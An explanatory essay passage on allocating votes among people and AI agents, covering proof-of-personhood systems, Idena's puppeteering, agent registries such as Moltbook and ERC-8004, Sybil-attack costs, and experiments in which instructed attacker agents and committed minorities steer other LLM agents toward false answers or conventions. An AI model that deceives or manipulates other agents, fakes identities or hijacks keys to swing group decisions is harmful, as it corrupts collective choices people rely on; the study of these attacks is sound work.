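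When turnout is low enough, the guardians can pass or veto a proposal alone, though Gonka describes their share as too small to do either. A veto takes more than 33.4 percent of the votes *cast*, so the guardians can block any proposal alone if turnout is below about three quarters of the voting power. A proposal needs a turnout of only 25 percent, so the guardians could even pass one if nobody else voted.

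These safeguards make up for the lack of specialised machines, which give Bitcoin miners a stake in the network's survival. Nakamoto argued that a miner with most of the computing power would earn more by following the rules than by destroying the value of its own coins. A rig that can only mine Bitcoin strengthens that incentive, because it loses its value if Bitcoin fails. AI chips have other uses, and Matveeva's slides invite owners to join Gonka when their hardware sits idle, with no long-term commitment. If only computing power counted, an attacker could rent enough chips to win one vote and then return them, much as Beanstalk's attacker did with borrowed money.

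## Votes per verified person: the record of proof of personhood

If each verified person has one vote, running more agents doesn't give anyone extra votes. The hard part is checking that nobody has more than one account, because a real person can pass a test for being human repeatedly, under a new name each time.

### Ways to recognise a newcomer

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, uses biometrics. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and software turns the iris image into a code. If the code matches nobody already enrolled, the person receives a World ID. False matches become more likely as the register grows. Suppose the codes of two different people match once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly reject about 1.8 percent of genuine newcomers. Demanding a closer match would reduce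 that figure but let more people enrol twice.

Other systems ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews several of them and argues that certificates from trusted authorities leave open who checks the authorities. In Proof of Humanity, applicants submit a video and a deposit, and at least one verified member must vouch for them (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, *Compressed to 0*, 2024). For several days, any member can challenge the application, and wins the deposit if an online court upholds the challenge. The chance to win the deposit gives members a reason to look for fakes, which vouching alone does not.

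A group can also test everyone at the same moment, as Idena does online. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) proposes "pseudonym parties", where people gather in an enclosed space, organisers close the entrances, and each person receives one digital token on the way out. Nobody gives a name or shows a document. If all the parties in a region take place at once, nobody can attend two. The tokens expire, so people have to come back for new ones.

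Finally, a system can rely on government documents. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and the issuing state's digital signature. Software can check the signature and confirm that a voter has a valid passport without revealing the voter's name.

| Method | What prevents a second account | How someone could still get extra votes | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris or face scan | Comparison with everyone enrolled | Buying accounts, deceiving the scanner | People far from a scanner |
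| Vouching | Members who check applicants | Fakes that vouch for more fakes | People who know no members |
| Simultaneous online test | Too little time to take it twice | Paying others to take it, using AI | People who are asleep or offline |
| Simultaneous gathering | Nobody can be in two places | Paying others to attend | People who can't travel |
| Government document | The state's own register | Second passports, invented citizens | People without papers |

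### Voting once without giving a name

A register of verified people could easily become a record of how each of them voted. Semaphore, a cryptographic scheme that World ID used at its launch, avoids this. It uses a hash function, the kind of scrambling function that Bitcoin miners use.

1. When a person enrols, their phone picks a long random number s and keeps it secret. The register stores only H(s).
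2. The register hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains, called the root.
3. For a vote with the label v, the phone calculates a tag, N = H(s, v).
4. The phone sends the ballot and N, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a number s for which H(s) is in the register and H(s, v) equals N. The proof shows that this is true and reveals nothing else.
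5. The voting software accepts the ballot if the proof is valid and no earlier ballot had the same N.

The proof shows that someone on the register has voted, but not who. Each vote has a different label, so a person's tag changes from one vote to the next and nobody can link their ballots. The proof stays short because connecting an entry to the root takes one hash per level, and a tree with 25 levels has room for about 33.6 million people.

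If Dee gives s to all seven agents, they all produce the same N, so only one of their ballots counts. Conitzer's coin-toss theorem no longer applies, because the rule uses information beyond the ballots.

N needs to be random, because if a system calculated it from passport details, the state that issued the passport could calculate it too and find out how its citizens voted.

Semaphore doesn't stop people from selling their votes. If the ballots are public, a voter can give s to a buyer, who calculates N and looks up the matching ballot. Cryptographers have designed systems that leave voters no way to prove how they voted. In another design, by Vitalik Buterin, each voter puts down a deposit that anyone with the voter's key can steal, so sharing the key is risky. These measures help if voters hold their own keys and understand them, but many of Idena's participants did not.

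### Idena and its puppeteers

Idena launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants went online at a fixed time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two different orders, only one of which told a sensible story. An unusually quick person might pass the test for two accounts, or very rarely three. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots succeeded in creating accounts between the launch and May 2022. Their description of what happened next is harsh, even though one of them, Nikulin, is a founder of Idena.

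Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up 20 percent of an account's earnings, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money by closing the account. A buyer could never be sure that the seller had not kept a copy of the key. The buyer would also have to pass the test again every few weeks.

Idena's rules did not stop operators from recruiting people, keeping the keys to their accounts and paying them to take each test. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering when the participants don't know about the keys or don't understand what they are for. The first clue was that many wallets sent their rewards to the same address at the same time. Then altered versions of Idena's software appeared that hid the keys from the people taking the tests. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people.

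The business was profitable. From January 2020 to May 2022, the median reward per round was $14 for about 15 minutes of work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another large pool operated. An operator who paid those wages would have spent 55 cents per person per round in Russia, or 18 cents in Indonesia, and kept the rest of the reward.

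Idena first added warnings to the puzzles, but they had little effect. Participants might not read them, and operators could replace anyone who objected. Members also considered expelling the known pools but expected them to come back in disguise.

In March 2021, Idena let accounts join pools openly instead. An operator could now run one computer for a whole pool, rather than one for each account, and decide how to share the rewards. In return, the pool had only one vote. Members no longer had to give the operator their keys.

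This made pools visible but also cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 percent of the network, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62 to 27 percent. On 7 May 2022, the network looked like this:

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside pools | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools | 12% | 12% | about 9% |
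| Pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. Every one showed signs that the operator held members' keys, such as many accounts joining or closing at almost the same moment. Payments between pools suggested that the 31 had only 23 separate controllers. Together they controlled at least 40 percent of all accounts and about 48 percent of rewards, and the three largest had 19 percent of accounts and 24 percent of rewards.

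Some members may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience, and one operator described the pool as a service. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that this was common, because they found no advertisements for one and no complaints from members who felt cheated, although thousands of accounts were involved. The Russian and Indonesian operators, who had about 14 percent of accounts, said they paid people to take the tests. An Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part. The 40 percent could also be too low, because it leaves out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5 percent of accounts.

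Nearly all of these accounts belonged to different people, so Idena's check for uniqueness worked. But with one vote per account, 23 operators would have had at least 40 percent of the votes.

The rule that gave each pool one vote prevented this. Accounts outside pools still had a large majority of the votes, and from May 2022 they used it to change the rewards. An account's reward now rose with the amount of money it had locked up, though less than proportionally. This brought wealth back into Idena, which was meant to ignore it, but it also made the operators' business less attractive, because they usually cashed out everything they could. Two of the three largest networks eventually closed, one of them after further changes.

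The rescue also depended on the operators caring more about saving money than about votes. They could have taken their accounts out of the pools and regained one vote for each account after three rounds. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw nobody do this, because pooling saved money. An operator who hoped to win control of a large treasury would probably have withdrawn the accounts to regain the votes.

### World ID in 2026

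Idena never had more than 16,000 accounts. World grew from about 3 million verified people in late 2023 to nearly 18 million in more than 160 countries by March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. In October 2026, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but users still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

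World is also moving into workplaces. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes a service for Zoom that compares a participant's Orb photograph with a live selfie and the video feed. If all three match, a badge appears on the call. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days. World offers to put Orbs in clients' offices so that staff can enrol there.

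Several regulators have objected to the way World gathers its data:

- In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning and called the collection of face and iris images excessive.
- In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had obtained consent by offering people its cryptocurrency.
- In October 2025, the Philippines' privacy commission ordered it to stop, also because the payments made users' consent invalid.

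Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have acted against it too.

The rulings in Kenya and the Philippines raise a problem for any system that pays people to enrol. Payment attracts people who need the money, and they may be the easiest to persuade to give up their accounts. Even without payment, an employee whose boss has installed an Orb may find it hard to refuse to enrol.

People were already selling World accounts in 2023. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports that sellers on Chinese websites offered accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, at one point allegedly for $30 each. The median proposal in *DAO-AI*'s sample had 145 voters. With one vote per account, a buyer could have outvoted all of them with 146 accounts, which would have cost $4,380 at that price.

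World has since added a check that compares a live selfie with the Orb photograph stored on the user's phone. If a voting system required this check for every ballot, someone who bought an account would need the seller's face each time. A one-time sale would then be worth much less, but the buyer could still pay the seller to appear for every vote, as Idena's operators did. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that puppeteering spread on Idena after the network made accounts hard to sell, so they expect operators elsewhere to turn to puppeteering once sales become difficult.

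### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials*, an August 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, makes a more general proposal. A government, company or other organisation could issue the credentials and choose how to check applicants. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to link what that person does on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites compare records. Semaphore's tags can prevent this linking if each website has its own label v.

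Adler and colleagues expect several issuers to exist, so that people have a choice and no single organisation can shut someone out of the internet. Five issuers would limit someone who runs thousands of fake accounts to five, but even a few extra votes can change the result of a close vote. In the earlier example, Dee could overturn the 3–2 majority with three credentials. To prevent this, the group could accept only one issuer, but that issuer would then control who can vote. Alternatively, the issuers could compare their registers to find duplicates, but this would make privacy harder to protect.

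Buterin raised a different objection in June 2025, in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* ("ZK" stands for zero-knowledge). If each person has exactly one identity, a government or employer can demand the secret behind it and see everything that person has done under it. In Semaphore, anyone who obtains s can calculate all of that person's tags. Buterin would rather have many overlapping systems in which a second identity is possible but expensive. That would help someone who needs to speak under another name, but people who could afford a second identity would have a second vote.

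Belshaw's *Securing Verifiable Credentials for a world of agentic AI* describes PACT, a credential with a counter that falls each time its owner shows it, so an AI agent with access to someone's browser could not show the same credential thousands of times. The counter does not limit how many credentials a person can hold.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, is working on ways for users to authorise AI agents and for websites to check that authorisation. Google and Mastercard have contributed designs. Websites could then confirm that an agent acts for a particular account holder, but that person could still have ten accounts and authorise an agent from each. Allocating one vote per person would also require a check that nobody is registered more than once.

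### Agents that act for a verified person

World combined the two in March 2026 with AgentKit, which lets verified people lend their proof of personhood to AI agents. Unchained reports that World later opened AgentKit to more individual users. The owner registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a public registry on World's blockchain. According to documentation from Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, this takes a single transaction and the owner must have visited an Orb. When the agent visits a website, it signs a message, and the website can check that the agent is linked to a verified person.

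According to AlexaBlockchain, websites can count usage per person, so several agents with the same owner share one allowance. World designed this partly for ticket sales. One of its engineers told DL News that agents able to pay could otherwise buy up everything in short supply.

If a voting system allowed Dee one ballot, Dee would have to choose which of the seven agents cast it. Otherwise, the first to respond would vote for all of them. The system could let a later ballot replace an earlier one, so Dee could correct an agent's mistake before voting closed.

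The registry shows that a real person registered a wallet, but not who gives the agent its instructions. An operator could pay 500 people to register 500 wallets and then run all the agents. This might be cheaper than puppeteering on Idena, where the operator had to bring people back every few weeks. If the registration never expired, each person would have to help only once. Asking owners to confirm their agent before every vote would raise the operator's costs, but it would also make having an agent much less convenient.

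Checking that owners are real and unique also doesn't prevent influence over shareholder votes from becoming concentrated, which could happen if many people rely on the same few AI systems.

### Exclusion, issuers and better AI

Every method in the table leaves some people out. Ford argues that digital identity systems are vulnerable to exclusion, theft and coercion, and that people who lose an identity should not lose their right to take part. People can't change their irises the way they can replace a stolen password. The hour of a test can also exclude people. Until 2023, Idena held its tests at 13:30 Universal Time, which is 5:30 or 6:30 a.m. in California.

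Pseudonym parties avoid some of these problems, since they need no documents or scans. To counter coercion and vote-buying, Ford also suggests giving each participant a moment alone under physical protection. An operator could still pay people to attend, but would find it harder to control what they did there. But someone would have to organise the events repeatedly, and people who are ill, in prison or far from the nearest one could not attend.

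An issuer that added 1,000 invented people to its register could cast 1,000 votes, and zero-knowledge proofs would make those ballots indistinguishable from genuine ones. The same privacy would have made Idena's puppeteers harder to find, because Ohlhaver and colleagues relied on public records that linked accounts to pools. Independent audits of new enrolments would help, although auditors would need to see some personal data. A group could also require a larger majority to allow for a limited share of fake voters.

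Commercial interests add to the concern. Torpey reports that Pantera Capital and Bain Capital's crypto arm bought World's tokens, and that Pantera and Bain Capital later became early partners in the Zoom service. Torpey also reports that Altman runs another company, whose AI makes fake video easier to produce. Ohlhaver and colleagues worry that if one network becomes dominant, people who distrust it might join anyway because they would otherwise have no vote, which would make it harder for anyone else to stay out.

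Better AI weakens some tests much more than others. Models can now interpret photographs and follow a story, so Idena's original puzzles no longer reliably keep bots out. In August 2022, Idena began adding visual noise to its images to make them harder for software to read. Video applications are vulnerable to deepfakes. In-person checks are harder to fool, because an attacker has to bring a real person or deceive the equipment. But World expects determined attackers to deceive or compromise some Orbs, according to its technical paper.

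### No vote for an AI in its own right

All of these methods count humans, so an AI agent can vote only on behalf of a human. Schwitzgebel's 200 duplicates would have no vote even after twenty years of separate lives, because they have no irises to scan and no passports. A puzzle that they could solve would not keep out new copies, which could solve it too.

Vouching is the only method here that could admit the 200 duplicates without requiring a body or a state's approval. Members who had worked with one of them for years could say that it was a separate individual, but they would probably know little about who controlled the computer it ran on. If the computer's owner could rewrite the duplicate's goals before a vote, the duplicate would depend on that owner even more than Idena's participants depended on the operators who held their keys.

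## Votes per registered agent: the record of agent platforms and registries

AI agents can't be identified by irises or passports, as people can, but they can be registered. Some platforms require registration before agents may post or trade, and a group could give each registered agent one vote. An entry in a register shows that someone who controls a particular password or cryptographic key once submitted a name. Whether it shows anything more depends on the register. The largest test so far was Moltbook, the social network for AI agents.

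### How Moltbook counted agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Its agents write posts, comment and vote on one another's contributions, and they collect a score called karma. To join, an agent downloaded a file of instructions from the site and ran the commands in it, as the programmer Simon Willison described. A copy of the instructions on Playbooks gives three steps:

1. The agent sends Moltbook a name and a short description.
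2. Moltbook replies with an API key (a password for software), a verification code and a link.
3. The agent passes the link to its owner, who claims the agent by posting a tweet.

In a later version, which LM Studio reproduces, owners also confirm an email address.

The first step didn't identify a model, a computer or a person, and Moltbook set no limit on how often anyone could repeat it. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's account of its own investigation, reports that anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple loop. According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, Wiz researcher Gal Nagli claimed on X to have registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. Nagli also told Nolan (2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*) that registering a million would take minutes.

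The average of 88 agents for each of about 17,000 owners comes from the site's database, which Wiz found open to anyone. If the total of 1.5 million agents included Nagli's accounts, one researcher had created a third of the total, and the other million agents averaged 59 per owner. There may also have been fewer than 17,000 people, because owners identified themselves with accounts on X, and one person can have several.

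Most agents registered on Moltbook did nothing that others could see. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected nearly all of the site's posts and most of its comments from the first 61 days, and found 175,036 agents that had written something. That is about 6 percent of the 2.8 million agents counted on the site's homepage, as shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Under one vote per registered agent, the other 94 percent could have outvoted them if their owners had told them to vote.

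A few operators also produced much of the activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments over 14 days, with timing coordinated to less than a second. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) traced clusters of puppet accounts with related names, which promoted cryptocurrencies and leaked passwords. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes two spam campaigns, probably run by a single operator, that produced 7,179 posts.

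Registration didn't show that an agent was an AI, since people could post to Moltbook themselves. Li tried to tell the two apart by the timing of their posts. Most of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular gaps between posts suggest that a person was giving orders. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 percent posted regularly and 55 percent irregularly, with the rest in between. The method works only for accounts whose owners aren't trying to hide, because anyone who knew about it could write a script that posts every four hours.

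### Moltbook after the breach

Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. After the platform intervened, the four busiest accounts' share of activity fell to 0.5 percent. But the reset also removed ordinary users. According to Li, three quarters of the agents that had posted regularly before the shutdown never appeared again in the study. Agents with irregular timing came back first, presumably because someone was watching them, as an operator who planned to win a vote would be.

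In early February, Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep humans out. The test is a maths problem about lobsters, written in garbled text, with a time limit that suits a language model better than a person. People can get around it by giving the problem to an AI. A worse flaw for voting is that if an agent can solve the problem, so can every copy of it.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders for its Superintelligence Labs, according to DW. Meta's Vishal Shah, quoted in The Decoder, said the Moltbook team had given agents a way to verify their identity, which established a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners." By early June, the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, and owners had verified 206,839 of them, or 7 percent. One vote per verified agent would be much safer than one per registered agent, but it still wouldn't be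 one per owner, because in February, at least, one owner's account could control hundreds of agents.

### What an identifier belongs to

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, is a more careful attempt to register agents. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to Singh (2026). It has three registries, which record who an agent is, what its clients think of it, and whether anyone has checked its work. Ethereum's specification leaves the method of checking open. For example, other parties might repeat the job with money at stake or supply a cryptographic proof. RNWY, a company that sells an additional identity service, reports on its page *ERC-8004* that more than 24,000 agents registered in the standard's first week on Ethereum's main network.

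According to Datawallet's *ERC-8004 Explained*, each entry contains the agent's number and a link to a file elsewhere that describes the agent. Agents are numbered consecutively as they register. The entry is a token of the kind used for digital art, and its owner can change the link, sell the token or let someone else manage it.

The identifier belongs to whoever holds the key to the wallet containing its token. If Dee makes six copies of an agent, the registry still shows one entry, which the copies can share. Under one vote per entry, Dee would have one vote until the copies registered separately. If Dee replaces the agent's model, the identifier and reviews stay the same. If the agent splits into two forks, the registry doesn't show which is the original, and the fork with the key keeps the identifier.

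Schwitzgebel's 200 independent duplicates would do better with votes per registered agent than under any system that counts humans, because each could register without a body or anyone's permission. Dee's spare copies could also register this way.

Xia and colleagues describe two other standards that record more. Under ERC-8126, agents register themselves, go through several checks and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. A token that follows ERC-7857 can carry an agent's encrypted model parameters. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents were final when Xia and colleagues surveyed them.

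MolTrust, a registry run from Zurich, gives each agent a decentralised identifier, which is a name in a standard web format. The agent proves the name is its own by signing with a key. A separate signed document records who authorised the agent, what it may do and when its permission expires. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that may place orders up to a set value between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. If Dee's seven copies each had such a document, the documents could show that Dee had authorised them all, but only if Dee used the same identity every time.

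A registry could in principle attach identifiers to something other than a key:

| Identifier belongs to | Votes for Dee's seven copies | Votes for Ada, Ben and Eli if they use the same model | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's exact weights | 1, or 7 if Dee alters each slightly | 1 between them | New identifier |
| The running instance | 7 | 3 | New identifier, as after any restart |
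| A key or token | As many as Dee registers | At least 3, if each registers | Same identifier |
| The owner | 1 | 3 | Same identifier |

A fingerprint of the weights is an unreliable way to recognise copies. It would count millions of unrelated users of the same popular model as one voter, and changing a single number in the weights would produce a new fingerprint. Only the rule in the last row gives everyone in the example the right number of votes, and it requires the registry to identify the owners.

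### What it costs to win

Suppose one side leads by m votes and each new identity costs F. The other side needs m + 1 more votes, so it can buy the result for about

(m + 1) × F.

If the rules break ties in its favour, m identities are enough.

A Moltbook account was free. On Ethereum, every operation uses "gas", which the user pays for. Xia and colleagues cite measurements in which creating a simple smart account (an account controlled by a program) used 381,489 gas, about 18 times as much as a plain transfer. If a unit of gas costs a billionth of an ether and an ether costs $2,000, the smart account costs about 76 cents. Attackers can avoid this fee by using ordinary wallets, which are free to create. The Circle researchers' figures for Uniswap, from around April 2026, imply that funding a wallet and voting with it cost about 28 cents. An ERC-8004 entry would add another transaction fee.

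| Identity | F | Margin of 1 vote | Margin of 100 | Margin of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook account, early 2026 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ethereum wallet, funded and used once | $0.28 | $0.56 | $28 | $2,800 |
| Ethereum smart account | $0.76 | $1.52 | $77 | $7,600 |
| World account, at the alleged 2023 price | $30 | $60 | $3,030 | $300,030 |

Raising the fee enough to deter a serious buyer would shut out nearly everyone else. If a vote decides who gets $1 million and the usual margin is 100, F would have to be about $9,900. (A rule that gives extra ballots less effect could manage with a smaller fee, at the price of leaving some results to chance.)

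The buyer may also pay much less than the formula suggests. Someone who spends $77 on smart accounts can use them in 50 votes, which comes to about $1.50 per vote plus the cost of casting the ballots. Under ERC-8004, the buyer could then sell the identities, because they are transferable, according to Monad's guide for developers.

Stealing existing votes can be even easier than registering new agents. Until Wiz reported the open database, anyone could have taken any Moltbook agent's key and acted in its name. *When Agents Talk* lists a post written to get other agents to cast three upvotes with their own keys. Switching a vote from one side to the other changes the margin by two, so an attacker can overturn a lead of 100 with 51 hijacked agents instead of 101 new ones.

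A group can make it harder to buy a win by hiding the running total. A buyer who sees a lead of 100 just before voting closes will buy exactly 101 identities. If the register closes before voting starts, the buyer has to guess, and might need 1,001 identities to be safe. At 28 cents each, those would cost about $280. NEAR advises designers to state such deadlines and the rules for ties in advance, and to watch for coordinated creation, funding or use of accounts.

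### Waiting and earning a reputation

A group could require agents to have been on the register for some time, say six months, before they can vote. This stops anyone who learns of a vote a week ahead from registering extra agents for it. It does little against someone who plans ahead, because a thousand identities can wait out the same six months without the agents running. Waiting also costs little, since tying up 28 cents for a year at 5 percent interest costs 1.4 cents.

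People unwilling to wait for an identity to age could buy an old one. The registry could reset an identity's age whenever its token changes hands, and RNWY offers an identity that nobody can transfer to another wallet. But the owner can still sell the wallet's key, and the registry would record no change. The buyer would mainly worry that the seller had kept a copy of the key, the same risk that made Idena accounts hard to sell.

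Requiring good reviews as well as age seems stronger, since an agent has to do something to get them, but Dee's seven agents could get them by hiring one another. Under ERC-8004, clients publish their feedback and can attach proof that they paid for the work. If each agent hired and reviewed the other six, they would have 42 reviews, all with genuine proofs of payment. Dee would lose only the transaction fees, because the payments would all go to Dee's own agents.

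Dee could also pay strangers for praise. Steemit, an older blogging site on a blockchain, let users vote on posts and paid the writers of popular ones. Users apparently sold votes there with little effort to hide it. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) examined 18.2 million payments between users and found that 28 percent carried a message containing only a link to a post. The study treated such a payment as a suspected vote purchase if the recipient then voted for that post within a week.

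Even an uncorrupted score may be a poor basis for voting power. Li cites an analysis of Moltbook in which upvotes had a Gini coefficient of 0.979, on a scale where 0 means everyone gets the same and 1 means one recipient gets everything. If voting power followed karma, a few accounts would control the result. One account in Wiz's report had 502,223 karma but only 18 followers. That gap may have an innocent explanation, but Wiz also found that outsiders could alter the site's data, and questioned whether its votes and karma scores were reliable.

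An operator can earn good reputations for many copies of an agent without cheating. If one of Dee's agents does excellent work, its copies will do equally good work for other clients, and all seven will deserve their reviews. They might even earn enough to cover their costs while they wait for an important vote. Reputation is worth considering when a group wants to pool information, because it is some evidence of how good an agent's judgment is, but it doesn't show whether seven good agents are independent of one another.

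### Endorsements that anyone can check

Kroehl's paper, from June 2026, looks for that independence in the pattern of endorsements. It is written for groups such as a consortium of companies that don't trust one another and want proof that whoever keeps the membership list follows the agreed rules. The members here are the operators of agents, not the agents themselves. Its Combined Evidence Protocol gives a positive result only if all of these hold:

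- The thresholds have been public for 31 days, and no qualified member has objected.
- At least 101 members have passed a check for fake identities.
- These members form at least four independent clusters.
- No member has more than 10 percent of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33 percent.

The data go into permanent public storage in a protected form. Everyone who runs the calculation gets the same answer, so they don't have to trust an official count. At first, only verifiers under contract can run the calculation, but Kroehl plans to open the check to others later with zero-knowledge proofs.

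The protocol finds clusters by comparing members' endorsers with a version of the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of endorsers that two members share by the number that either of them has. If two members have ten endorsers each and share nine, the result is 9/11, or 82 percent. This is above the 80 percent threshold, so they belong to the same cluster. If they share seven, the result is 7/13, or 54 percent, and they count as separate unless a chain of other members connects them.

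Fabricated identities could still produce a fabricated consensus if their owner planned the endorsements, although Kroehl concludes that they can't. An operator could create 101 identities and divide them into groups of 26, 25, 25 and 25, each with its own set of endorsers. With equal weights, each identity would have about 1 percent of the total and the largest group about 26 percent, well within both limits. After waiting 31 days, the operator would have a positive result that anyone could reproduce, because the calculation is correct even though the 101 members are fake.

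The identities would first have to pass MolTrust's checks for fakes. Both sides must sign a record of each transaction, which Kroehl says forces attackers to steal keys instead of inventing identities. This is true for faking a deal with an honest agent, but an operator who owns both sides can sign for both. Agents also lose points unless their endorsements come from at least three lines of business, such as travel, music and shopping. This rule makes the operator's work slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

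Honest groups could fail the same test. If 40 of 101 companies work in one industry and have nearly the same partners, they form a cluster with about 40 percent of the weight, which makes the result negative. A saboteur needs only one qualified identity, because a single objection is enough to block a positive result.

Nobody knows how well the protocol would resist a real attack. In June, MolTrust's registry held only dozens of agents, compared with the 44,355 ERC-8004 agents its scanner had found. Some parts the protocol needs also did not exist then. Kroehl acknowledges that the thresholds are rules of thumb that no large attack has tested.

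MolTrust's most promising defence may be that an operator's past violations carry over to any agent the operator registers later. Losing 101 identities at once, and never being able to register again, would be a much greater loss to an operator than 101 fees. But if the registry identifies operators only by a key, an operator can make a new key and start with a clean record. The penalty would last only if someone checked who the operator was, for example against company records or a registry required by law.

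## Experiments in which some AI agents are copies or act as a bloc

Registries and identity checks can limit how many votes Dee's seven copies cast, but the copies can still talk to the other agents before the vote. Suppose each person has one vote and Yes leads 3–2. If the copies persuade Eli's agent to switch from Yes to No, No wins 3–2, although Dee still has only one vote.

Extra agents can therefore sway a decision by casting votes and by changing what other agents believe. Restricting copies' votes stops only the first effect, and experiments with groups of AI agents suggest that the second is often larger.

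### The naming game

The best-known of these experiments involves no ballots at all. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which Science Advances published in 2025, studied how agents settle on a shared name for something. Each population ran on a single model and usually had 24 agents. The game works like this:

1. Two agents, picked at random, each choose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice.
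2. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.
3. Each agent remembers its last few games, usually five, and uses them to choose its next name.

The agents' instructions didn't mention a wider population, yet every population agreed on one name, usually within 15 rounds. The winning name was not random. Given the letters Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about equally often, but populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs.

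The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter, with a committed minority that always gave the other. They looked for the smallest minority that could convert everyone else.

| Model | Agents | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 | 10 |
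| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) | 10 |

If the Claude population had voted on the letter at the start, the five committed agents would have lost 19–5. After converting the other 19, they would have won 24–0. If the five had shared one vote, they would still have won 20–0.

Voting rules also can't govern conventions that nobody votes on. Baronchelli expects agents that trade for different owners to settle on prices and standard terms in much the same way, without anyone authorising them.

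Later work suggests that no single percentage is a safe limit on the size of a committed group. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that in populations of a DeepSeek model, 3 percent of agents could move the rest from one convention to another, but moving them in the opposite direction took more than 63 percent. A committed group could sometimes succeed with fewer agents by first moving the population to a third convention, although fewer than 10 percent of these detours reduced the total number needed over both steps.

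The size of the committed minority needed also depends on its position in the network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents that could interact only with their neighbours. The simulations used response probabilities already extracted from four models, with 200 runs for each size of minority. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median share needed was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they held the least-connected positions. Under one agent, one vote, all of these agents would have equal votes, even though some would interact with far more agents than others.

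### One false answer in a group of ten

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra voices lead a group into error, which the naming game can't show because no name is right or wrong. In each conversation, ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. None, one or three of the ten were attackers, instructed to argue for a particular false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the other agents what they thought the answer was. With six models and 143 questions, they ran 858 conversations for each number of attackers.

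Without an attacker, 0.6 percent of the ordinary agents ended up with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8 percent, and three raised it to 60.5 percent. The first attacker caused most of the increase, so a rule that let Dee send only one agent to the discussion would have limited benefit.

Huang and colleagues measured beliefs, not votes, but their figures allow a rough estimate of both effects. Suppose the three attackers vote for the false answer and each of the other seven votes for its private answer. The false answer then gets these average shares of the vote:

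| Votes for the three attackers | If the other agents believed what they do without attackers | With the beliefs measured after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| One each | 30% | 72% |
| One between them | 13% | 65% |
| None | 0.6% | 60.5% |

Taking away all the attackers' votes lowers the false answer's share by only 12 points after a discussion. (The shares are averages over many conversations, so they are not the chance that the false answer wins.)

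The damage was also hard to see from the public discussion. With three attackers, ordinary agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6 percent of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 percent. A secret ballot could therefore produce many more votes for the false answer than observers of the discussion would expect. Adding honest agents helped little. An agent alone with an attacker ended up with the false answer 45.6 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent for agents in a group of ten, a difference that was not statistically significant.

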